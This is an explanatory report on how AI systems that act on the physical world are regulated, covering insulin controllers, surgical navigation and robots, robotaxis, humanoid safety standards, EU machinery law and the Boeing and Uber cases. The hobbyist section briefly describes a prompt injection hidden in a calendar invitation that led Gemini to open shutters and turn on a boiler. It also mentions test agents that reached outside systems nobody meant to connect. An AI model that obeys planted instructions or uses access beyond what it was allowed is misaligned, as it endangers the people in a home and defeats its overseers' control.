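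The best available count comes from *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026), which sorts the 1,357 entries on the FDA's January 2026 list of AI devices by main function. Of these, 780 interpret images or signals, and 380 give a clinician a risk score, alert or prediction. Only 104, or 7.7 percent, help plan, guide or deliver treatment. This group includes software that plans radiotherapy or calculates a dose for a doctor to check, so the number that drive an actuator during treatment is probably much smaller.

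Many devices that only provide information still leave the clinician a limited role. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* examined 104 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023. Users had to confirm or approve the output of 52 percent of them. Another 21 percent made a decision on their own, but such a decision need not cause any physical movement. For example, software may put a suspected stroke case at the front of a radiologist's queue.

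### Premarket approval and clearance by similarity

A company generally needs premarket approval to sell a high-risk device in the United States, which requires showing that the device is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, it can use the 510(k) route and show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and it creates a category that later devices can join through 510(k).

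Insulin systems have used all three routes. In 2016 Medtronic's MiniMed 670G became the first system of its kind to receive premarket approval. The FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ controller through De Novo in 2019 and cleared Insulet's Omnipod 5 through 510(k) in 2022. The De Novo decision created a new device category whose conditions included data on clinical performance, so the 510(k) route still required evidence from patients.

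AI-driven medical devices often don't get approval to act on a patient. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026.

| Route | Authorisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

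The 510(k) process clears a device based on its similarity to an older one, and for many AI devices the chain of older devices leads back to ones without AI. That seems acceptable when the AI does the same job and the company can measure how well it does it. But similarity to an older device is weak evidence of how a network will behave under distribution shift, which may not have affected the older device.

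AI-enabled medical devices often get approval with little clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found only six with a reported randomised trial. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 devices, 24 percent of which had no clinical performance study. It also cites a finding that devices approved without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, although companies that skip such studies may also be less careful in other ways.

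### What the insulin trials and recalls show

The evidence for automated insulin delivery is much better. In a trial of Control-IQ published in 2019, researchers randomly assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to a sensor and a pump without automatic dosing. Over six months, the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent in the automated group and stayed at 59 percent in the other group. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points equals about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent less time with dangerously low glucose.

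Trials like this can measure a benefit that nearly everyone gets, but they are too small to measure rare harm. The main study of the MiniMed 670G recorded no severe episodes of low glucose in 12,389 patient-days. By the rule for failure-free tests, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that such episodes occur less often than about once in 11 years of use. That could still be a large improvement for a patient who already has such episodes, but an airliner's regulator would not accept it as evidence of safety.

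Recalls reveal some of the rarer problems, and three of the largest had nothing to do with how the software calculates doses:

- In 2020 the FDA announced a recall of Medtronic pumps, including the 670G, because a ring that holds the insulin cartridge in place could break or be missing. Medtronic had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death.
- In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. The FDA counted 224 reported injuries.
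- In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave false low readings, and reported 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths possibly linked to them. Some automated pumps can use these sensors, though the totals also cover people who dose themselves by hand.

The controller can't correct a false low glucose reading. It may respond exactly as its designers intended and still give too little insulin.

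### Which insulin controllers learn?

The MiniMed 670G sets the insulin dose based on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing, a standard method in process plants. Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 use a mathematical model of the body to predict glucose and choose doses from that prediction. Engineers can read the equations, and none of these controllers depends on a neural network.

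The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, learns in the sense that it starts with only the user's weight and then adapts its dosing to that person. In the FAA's terms this is "learning" AI, which aviation regulators still treat as a research topic. The comparison is slightly unfair because the iLet adjusts its doses within a method that engineers designed.

In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to copy an existing insulin controller and tested both on 15 people, for 20 hours each. Glucose stayed in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original, and the network needed about a sixth of the computing. An advantage of copying a controller is that engineers can compare the network with the original on any input. But from 300 hours without a serious adverse event,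 they can conclude only that such events happen less than about once in 100 hours.

Other research uses AI to recommend doses as well as to deliver them. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports a trend towards more automation but describes the evidence as preliminary.

The machines that act on patients overlap very little with the FDA's AI list. The clinical chemistry panel, which handles insulin controllers, has only nine of Alshahrani's 1,614 entries. None of the nine came through premarket approval, so the MiniMed 670G is apparently not among them.

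### Approving updates in advance

If every retrained network needed a new application, companies might leave known faults uncorrected for months. To avoid this, the FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the original device.

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release updates within it without a new application. The agency issued final guidance for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Plans can accompany applications by any of the three routes, but changes outside the plan may still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

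Suppose a company wants to retrain a learned insulin controller every year. Its plan might allow new data from the same kind of sensor, but not a higher maximum dose or use by young children. It might also require that the share of time users' glucose stays in range fall by no more than one percentage point from one version to the next. Eleven such updates could cancel an 11-point benefit, the size found in the Control-IQ trial, even though every version passed. A better plan would compare each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

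In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Since February 2026, its quality rules for manufacturers have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management, so a company can more easily use one quality system in several countries.

At the same time, the agency lost many of its AI specialists, according to a Reuters investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). About 15 of 40 AI scientists in one unit left or lost their jobs early in 2025, and two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. A government spokesman replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting. Authorisations also rose from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025, adding to the remaining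 reviewers' work.

### AI added to a surgical navigation system

The same investigation describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. A surgeon who relies on a wrong position may cut in the wrong place, even though TruDi doesn't move the instruments. Its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would now use machine learning.

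TruDi had been on the market for about three years before that, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and by November 2025 these included at least ten injuries. Most of the injury reports allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Two patients suffered strokes after damage to a major artery and have sued. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology to release it quickly. Reuters couldn't verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it.

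These figures amount to roughly nine times as many reports a year after the change, but they don't show that the AI caused any of the reported incidents. Nobody has published how many operations used TruDi in each period, and if use also grew ninefold, the rate of reports per operation didn't change. One incident can produce several reports, publicity may encourage people to file them, and many reports lack detail. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

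Integra is right about what the reports can prove, but the reports are a good reason to look for better evidence. The device's logs could show whether it displayed a wrong position before an injury and which part of the software calculated that position. Investigators could then tell faults in the learned component from faults in the older tracking system. The FDA recommends logs that support this kind of analysis for devices that adjust treatment automatically, and such logs would be just as useful for devices that guide surgeons.

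### A robot that operated on pig gallbladders

Almost all surgical robots leave the decisions to the surgeon. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded them by autonomy in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. At Level 1 the surgeon controls every movement, and at Level 3 the robot performs a whole task under supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86 percent of FDA-cleared robots at Level 1 and 6 percent at Level 3.

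Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University went further in 2025, in an experiment outside the approval process. They trained a robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal by showing it recordings of people doing the work on pig tissue, with descriptions of each step. One network uses the camera images to select the next instruction in words, such as gripping a duct or moving an arm slightly to the left. A second network turns the instruction into movements. If the second network makes a mistake, the first can issue a correction.

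The robot had to clip and cut a duct and an artery, a sequence of 17 tasks. It succeeded without human help on all eight gallbladders in the main test, none of which had been part of its training, but it was slower than a surgeon.

This is a remarkable result for a learned controller that handles soft tissue, which differs from one animal to the next. Still, a robot that fails in 31 percent of operations would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and a torn artery could not harm a patient.

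More varied training data might help with some of this. *SurgVIL* (2026), for example, tries to teach surgical robots from openly available videos of operations, but these mostly show what competent surgeons do when an operation goes well. The FDA would have to approve a trial before a US company could test such a robot on patients, and the company would need to explain what the robot does when an artery starts to bleed and how quickly a surgeon can take over.

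## Where can AI run a machine without prior approval?

A carmaker in the United States can sell a car steered by a neural network without federal permission, whereas Medtronic and Tandem needed the FDA's permission to sell their insulin controllers. The carmaker checks the car against the federal standards itself and declares that it complies. Makers of ordinary robots and home equipment don't need a safety regulator's approval in the United States either. In the European Union, an authority has to approve cars before sale. From January 2027 the EU will also require an outside assessment of some machines that use machine learning for a safety function, but much other machinery with a learned controller can still go on sale there based only on the maker's declaration that it complies.

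### Self-certification and the Cybercab

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, mirrors, lights and crash protection. None of the standards covers how well software drives in traffic, so a company that puts driverless software into an ordinary car can meet all of them without showing that the car stops at red lights. NHTSA doesn't examine a new model before sale, but afterwards it can test cars, question the maker, impose fines and order recalls.

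Tesla's driverless Model Y taxis are ordinary cars in this sense, but its Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin in September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1,000 of them the next day, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Later that month the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions under oath. A false or incomplete answer could cost the company up to $139 million, and the officer who signs it could go to prison for up to 15 years, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

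The question about brakes is probably the hardest for Tesla. The federal standard requires a foot control to activate the brakes, and the Cybercab has no pedal. NHTSA also wants to know whether Tesla certified the cars with temporary controls and then removed them. In June the agency proposed to modernise the brake standard for driverless vehicles, but Primary Ignition doesn't expect the change to take effect before 2028.

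Tesla could have applied for an exemption, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox did in August 2025. Zoox argued its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards, and NHTSA granted the exemption. An exemption amounts to prior approval and limits a company to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the limit would not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters no reasonable interpretation of the standards would make the car compliant.

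Tesla has answered the 21 questions, but the public version of its answers contains no information (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026). Meanwhile, the fleet kept growing, with 773 Cybercabs registered in Texas by 17 November (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). Two days later, Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Dallas, and it planned to deliver the first cars to private buyers in December (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

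Very little of this dispute concerns the AI. Tesla could resolve most of NHTSA's objections by adding a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors, without changing the software that drives the car.

### Recalls as a check on driving software

A carmaker that discovers a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and repair the cars for free. This is the main federal check on driving software, and it can work quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road and then drove into it. That day, Waymo sent an interim update to all 3,791 affected cars and restricted where they could go in severe weather, according to *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026).

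Waymo has had more trouble with two other problems, school buses and closed freeway lanes.

| Recall | What the cars did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | Violations continued, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 |
| May 2026 | Drove into flooded roads | Waymo restricted driving in severe weather |
| June 2026 | Entered closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times | Eleven more closed-lane incidents in October and November |
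| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes again | Waymo stopped using freeways while it worked on a fix |

Austin's school district listed 19 violations in 2025 and said at least five came after Waymo updated the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations behind NHTSA's new inquiry also followed the announced fix. In the construction-zone case, Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in the spring while it worked on the software (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026)).

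So a recall doesn't guarantee that the new software works. Nobody outside the company has to approve the fix before the cars use it, and a retrained network may handle the cases its engineers tried but fail in similar ones. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a failure. The closed-lane incidents alerted Waymo without hurting anyone, but a rarer failure might kill someone the first time it happens.

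The American system has an advantage, though. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers on city streets, so more people would probably have been hurt if regulators had spent years examining the software first.

### Three standards that American law doesn't require

Engineers who want better evidence than a federal certificate can use standards written for the purpose. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software. It has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (up to 4), and for how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (up to 3). If no score is zero, the total determines the level:

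| Total | 6 or less | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Ordinary quality management | A | B | C | D |

Suppose a fault makes a car drift towards the next lane on a motorway. Severity is 3 and exposure is 4. If a driver can easily steer back, controllability is 1, and the total of 8 gives level B. If the car has no driver, controllability is 3, and the total of 10 gives level D. Removing the driver can therefore make the safety work much more demanding, even when the steering hardware stays the same.

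In the San Antonio flood, the software detected the water and slowed the car, but its design allowed the car to continue. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which arise without a fault because the intended function isn't good enough for the situation. Companies using the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They change the design to address the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones by testing and driving until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Distribution shift mostly produces unknown scenarios, so ISO 21448 is more relevant to a neural network than ISO 26262 is. But it doesn't specify how long the search must last, and each company sets its own criteria for stopping.

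UL 4600 covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon specialist, led the work on the first edition. The standard lists many topics that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a number of test miles. The company has to choose measurements that would reveal after launch that part of its safety case is wrong. For example, if the safety case claims that the cars recognise closed lanes, but they drive into construction zones 13 times, the company should withdraw the claim and whatever it had concluded from it.

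No federal rule requires American carmakers to follow any of the three standards, though carmakers do write ISO 26262 into supplier contracts. A company can follow a standard selectively, and without mandatory disclosure, the public may find out only through a lawsuit.

### State permits and European type approval

American states decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and some require prior approval. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service, and companies need permission from a different state agency to carry paying passengers. Tesla still has to put a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Arizona gave Tesla a ride-hailing permit in November 2025, but the company needed further permits for robotaxis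 (RecentlyHeard, *Tesla Obtains Permit To Operate Ride-hail Service In Arizona*, 2025).

Texas requires much less. Since May 2026 a company has needed the state's authorisation, which is based largely on the company's own statements that its cars can obey traffic law, meet federal standards and come to a safe stop if the software fails. Tesla had 42 vehicles on the state's register when the register opened, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By 17 November Tesla had 1,507, more than Waymo's 1,321. The register doesn't show how many of these cars carry passengers.

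Waymo has much more evidence behind it than Tesla. It was giving over half a million rides a week in 11 American markets by May, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, mostly on slower roads in parts of six metropolitan areas. Human drivers would have about 0.4 serious crashes over that distance at the rate in Waymo's benchmark, so even a perfect record would be almost no evidence that Tesla's software prevents them. Texas authorises both fleets anyway, and Tesla hopes to add customers' own cars to its service in the second quarter of 2027.

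In Europe, a national authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157, which many European and Asian countries apply, allows a car to keep its lane by itself on a motorway at up to 130 km/h if a driver is ready to take over. Under EU rules from 2022, authorities can also approve fully driverless vehicles, initially up to 1,500 of each type a year. The authority audits how the company manages safety, reviews its safety documents and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads. A broader UN regulation that government experts have drafted for automated driving combines similar checks with reporting requirements once the cars are in service.

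Under Europe's type-approval rules, Tesla couldn't have launched the Cybercab on its own declaration. But a few weeks of track testing can't reveal failures that happen once in millions of miles. Most of the evidence also comes from the manufacturer, and Volkswagen got its diesel cars through type approval by cheating on emissions tests. Still, the rules ensure that someone outside the company reads the safety argument before the car carries passengers.

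### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid more dangerous

Most industrial robots have a simple safe state. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors lose power and brakes hold the arm in place. Cutting power to a two-legged robot may make it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

The difference comes from the support polygon, the area of floor enclosed by a robot's points of contact. A machine can stand still without toppling if its centre of mass is above this area. A trolley's wheels hardly move relative to its body, so it stays upright when the power fails. A walking robot's support polygon changes with every step, and its centre of mass may be outside the polygon for much of each step. Joint brakes help only if the robot is in a stable pose when they engage.

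In a study for the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give the average humanoid robot's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms. With two exceptions, the models they looked at have a hard outer shell. If a robot of height L tips over like a rigid pole, the top reaches the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For the average humanoid this is 6.9 m/s, or about 25 km/h. Starting from a lean of one degree, the fall takes less than two seconds. A real robot would probably crumple at the knees and land more slowly, but Prather and Keller warn that it could still trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

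Engineers could have the robot kneel or sit down before it loses power. Machinery standards already allow an emergency stop in which the machine comes to rest under control before the power goes off. But a humanoid can't sit down unless its balance software is working, so that software becomes part of the safety function. In many new robots, it is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The makers of such a robot would have to show that a learned controller is reliable enough for a safety function, a problem that TR 5469 leaves largely unsolved. They could write a conventional routine just for sitting down, but it would have to work from whatever posture the network had left the robot in.

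### ISO 25785-1 and the standards that already apply

ISO is preparing the first international safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. ISO describes them as industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The category includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The standard will cover the hazards of the robot itself, and a second part will cover installing it for a particular job.

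It applies only where the public has no access or restricted access, so it excludes homes and shops. It also doesn't cover robots that a person steers continuously or the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, told a conference in Seoul that the committee aims to publish the document in about May 2028, three years after the project was approved. She called that schedule fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part (ZDNet Korea). In late 2026 the document was a committee draft.

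Companies are already selling these robots without waiting for the standard. The proposal for the standard, circulated by the British trade association MTA, noted that such machines were already in use. Prather and Keller counted over 160 humanoid models from more than 120 companies. The Chinese company Unitree sells walking robots to anyone who can pay, and the start-up 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025. For at least another year and a half, buyers will have no agreed test for how a robot behaves when its balance fails. Meanwhile, manufacturers are choosing joints, brakes and computers that will be expensive to change later. Households may have to wait longer for a test, because the new standard won't cover home use.

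BSI explains in its notice of the proposal how the existing standards miss a walking robot in a factory.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, for example in homes | Industrial sites |
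| ISO 25785-1 (planned) | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Homes and public places |

A companion ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots also leaves out balancing machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that standards lag behind the technology.

A company that applies ISO 10218 to a humanoid still has to analyse the hazards, provide an emergency stop and show that each safety function is reliable enough. ISO/TS 15066 adds limits on how hard a robot may press on someone who works beside it, such as 140 newtons on the chest. A humanoid that slumps onto someone could exceed that limit even if its arms always moved gently, because a quarter of the average humanoid's weight is about 160 newtons.

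American employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and Europe's machinery law requires a risk assessment whether or not a suitable standard exists. But until 2028, no customer or regulator can ask for a certificate of compliance with ISO 25785-1.

### Hobbyists and small companies

Someone with access to a language model and a cheap motor controller can build an AI-operated machine at home without telling anyone. In January 2025 OpenAI, acting under its own terms of use, cut off an engineer who had used its voice software to control a motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired on spoken commands. OpenAI could do this because the rifle mount depended on its servers. A supplier can't cut off someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

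Most projects are far less alarming. In October 2025 the start-up Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner to run household errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 95 percent for people, but a small vacuum cleaner can do little damage. Early in 2026 many people installed OpenClaw, a free AI agent that began as one developer's side project, and some connected it to their lights and heating.

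An attacker can make home equipment more dangerous. In August 2025 Israeli researchers showed that they could hide instructions in a calendar invitation and make Google's Gemini assistant open the shutters of a flat and switch on its boiler. Google added defences against this kind of attack, called prompt injection, but a hobbyist's agent may have none. Several AI companies also disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems that nobody had meant to connect to them.

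Cars are a more serious case. The small Californian company comma.ai sells a device that can steer, accelerate and brake many ordinary cars, using an open-source neural network that isn't a language model. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sent questions about the company's first product in 2016, the founder cancelled it and released the software for free. Owners now install the software themselves and have to keep watching the road. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but the ban doesn't cover owners working on their own cars.

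In the United States, the applicable law depends mostly on who uses the machine. If a start-up sells a household robot, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, and the company must report serious hazards. If a workshop connects an agent to its own robot arm, the employer's general duty to its workers applies. A person who builds a machine for private use generally doesn't have to satisfy a product regulator, but anyone the machine injures can sue.

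The European rules apply more widely to small firms. A workshop that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has to assess the risks as if it were selling the machine. The same applies to a company that modifies a machine so heavily that new hazards arise, and connecting an agent to the controls could easily create such hazards. The new Machinery Regulation exempts private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use. It also requires that outside connections must not lead to a dangerous situation (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026, *Converging Safety and Security*). A draft standard, prEN 50742, sets out how to protect safety functions from corrupted data and commands. That should help against an attacker, but an authorised agent can still send an unsafe command over a secure connection.

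### The EU's rules for learned safety functions

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, the maker will still assess compliance itself. But if a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent assessment body must examine it before sale.

Suppose a neural network plans a warehouse robot's route, while a laser scanner and conventional software stop the robot when someone comes too close. The maker can assess this robot without outside approval. If a second neural network uses camera images to determine when the robot should stop, the maker needs an outside assessment of that network. This resembles the division in IEC 61508 between ordinary controllers and safety functions. The regulation also sets a few conditions for the route planner. A machine with self-evolving control must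 not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is likely to be disputed. A network whose parameters stay fixed after training doesn't evolve in any obvious sense while the robot works. The FAA calls this learned AI, as distinct from learning AI. If "self-evolving" covers only machines that keep learning in use, most vision systems that detect people would not need the outside assessment, which would defeat much of its purpose. If it also covers behaviour developed during training, far more robots will need the assessment.

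The EU's AI Act was originally going to apply to these machines as well. It classes AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. To avoid overlapping procedures, the EU changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply directly to AI in machinery, according to the legal text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cars and aircraft already had a similar arrangement.

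The high-risk duties will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation. They include managing risks, checking training data, keeping logs, allowing human oversight and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission has to write the machinery version, which must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
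| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, such as safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products, and by this date their equivalent for machinery |

A manufacturer therefore has to meet the general safety requirements first and may have to wait up to 18 months more for the detailed ones for AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that the EU's stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, companies may show that they comply by using standards written for the AI Act, once those exist. Until suitable standards are available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to limit their liability by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and considering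 the state of science and technology.

The Omnibus also clarified which AI counts as a safety component. Software counts if its failure would endanger people, even if nobody designed it to protect them, but not if it only improves performance or convenience. A humanoid's balance network seems to count. If the robot has to stay upright to be safe, and only the network can keep it upright, the network is performing a safety function. Its maker could still describe balancing as normal operation and treat the network as an ordinary controller to avoid the outside assessment, but this wouldn't change the network's function. The assessment body that examines the first such robot in 2027 will have no finished standard for balancing machines and no settled method for judging the network.

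## Does commercial pressure lead companies and engineers to bypass safety norms?

Commercial pressure has led companies to bypass safety norms, most clearly at Boeing. It is hard to say how often this happens, because investigators mostly study companies that have already had an accident. Companies can also bypass safety norms without breaking rules outright. Boeing technically met many rules while defeating their purpose, and Uber tested self-driving cars in a state where hardly any rules applied to them.

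Suppose a law requires boiler makers to test every gas valve before sale. A maker that skips the tests and signs the forms anyway breaks the norm. A maker that tests its valves in a clean laboratory, although its engineers know dust makes them stick, follows the wording of the norm but not its purpose. If a company invents a kind of valve that the law doesn't mention, no norm applies. Inspectors can catch the skipped tests, but only a better law would require testing with dust or cover the new valve.

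### Boeing and the cost of pilot training

The 737 MAX accidents involved conventional software, not AI. Boeing put larger engines on an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

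For certification, Boeing rated a wrong MCAS command as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. That rating allowed the company to rely on a single sensor. However, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the company did not change the design or the training after learning that pilots might be slow to diagnose the malfunction.

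The best evidence of a commercial motive concerns pilot training. Pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course if the FAA did not require simulator training, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines and easier to sell. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA did require it, according to a passage from the congressional investigation that AirInsight quotes. Southwest initially ordered 150 aircraft, so the clause could have cost Boeing at least $150 million.

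According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training, and proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In 2016, hours after a more powerful version won approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, later complained internally that managers had cited cost and the possible effect on pilot training when they rejected a system that might have detected false sensor readings.

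The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020) investigated for 18 months and listed production pressure among their five main themes. The case for a commercial motive rests largely on Boeing's own records, the contract and the minutes, so a possible political slant from the Democratic majority is less of a concern.

Much of what Boeing did technically complied with the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, complained that Boeing and the FAA considered the certification compliant, but "it was compliant and people died", as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports. The FAA had delegated some of its checks to Boeing employees. Its managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). An expert panel appointed by the US transport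 secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the delegation system was sound. If the FAA did follow its procedures, the crashes are a reason to doubt that the system was sound.

Boeing also broke some rules. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. In 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it kept delivering them and planned a repair for 2020. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022, so Boeing's admission does not prove that he deceived anyone.

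Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States, and longer in some countries. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion in the settlement, mostly as compensation to airlines. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and forbids them to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA.

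DO-178C could not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes on its own, because MCAS largely did what Boeing required. Boeing's mistake was in its assumptions about pilots, and a company could make the same mistake about the people who supervise a learned controller.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with software and sensors by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, and it had a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

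| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The software detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second. |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. |
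| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel. |

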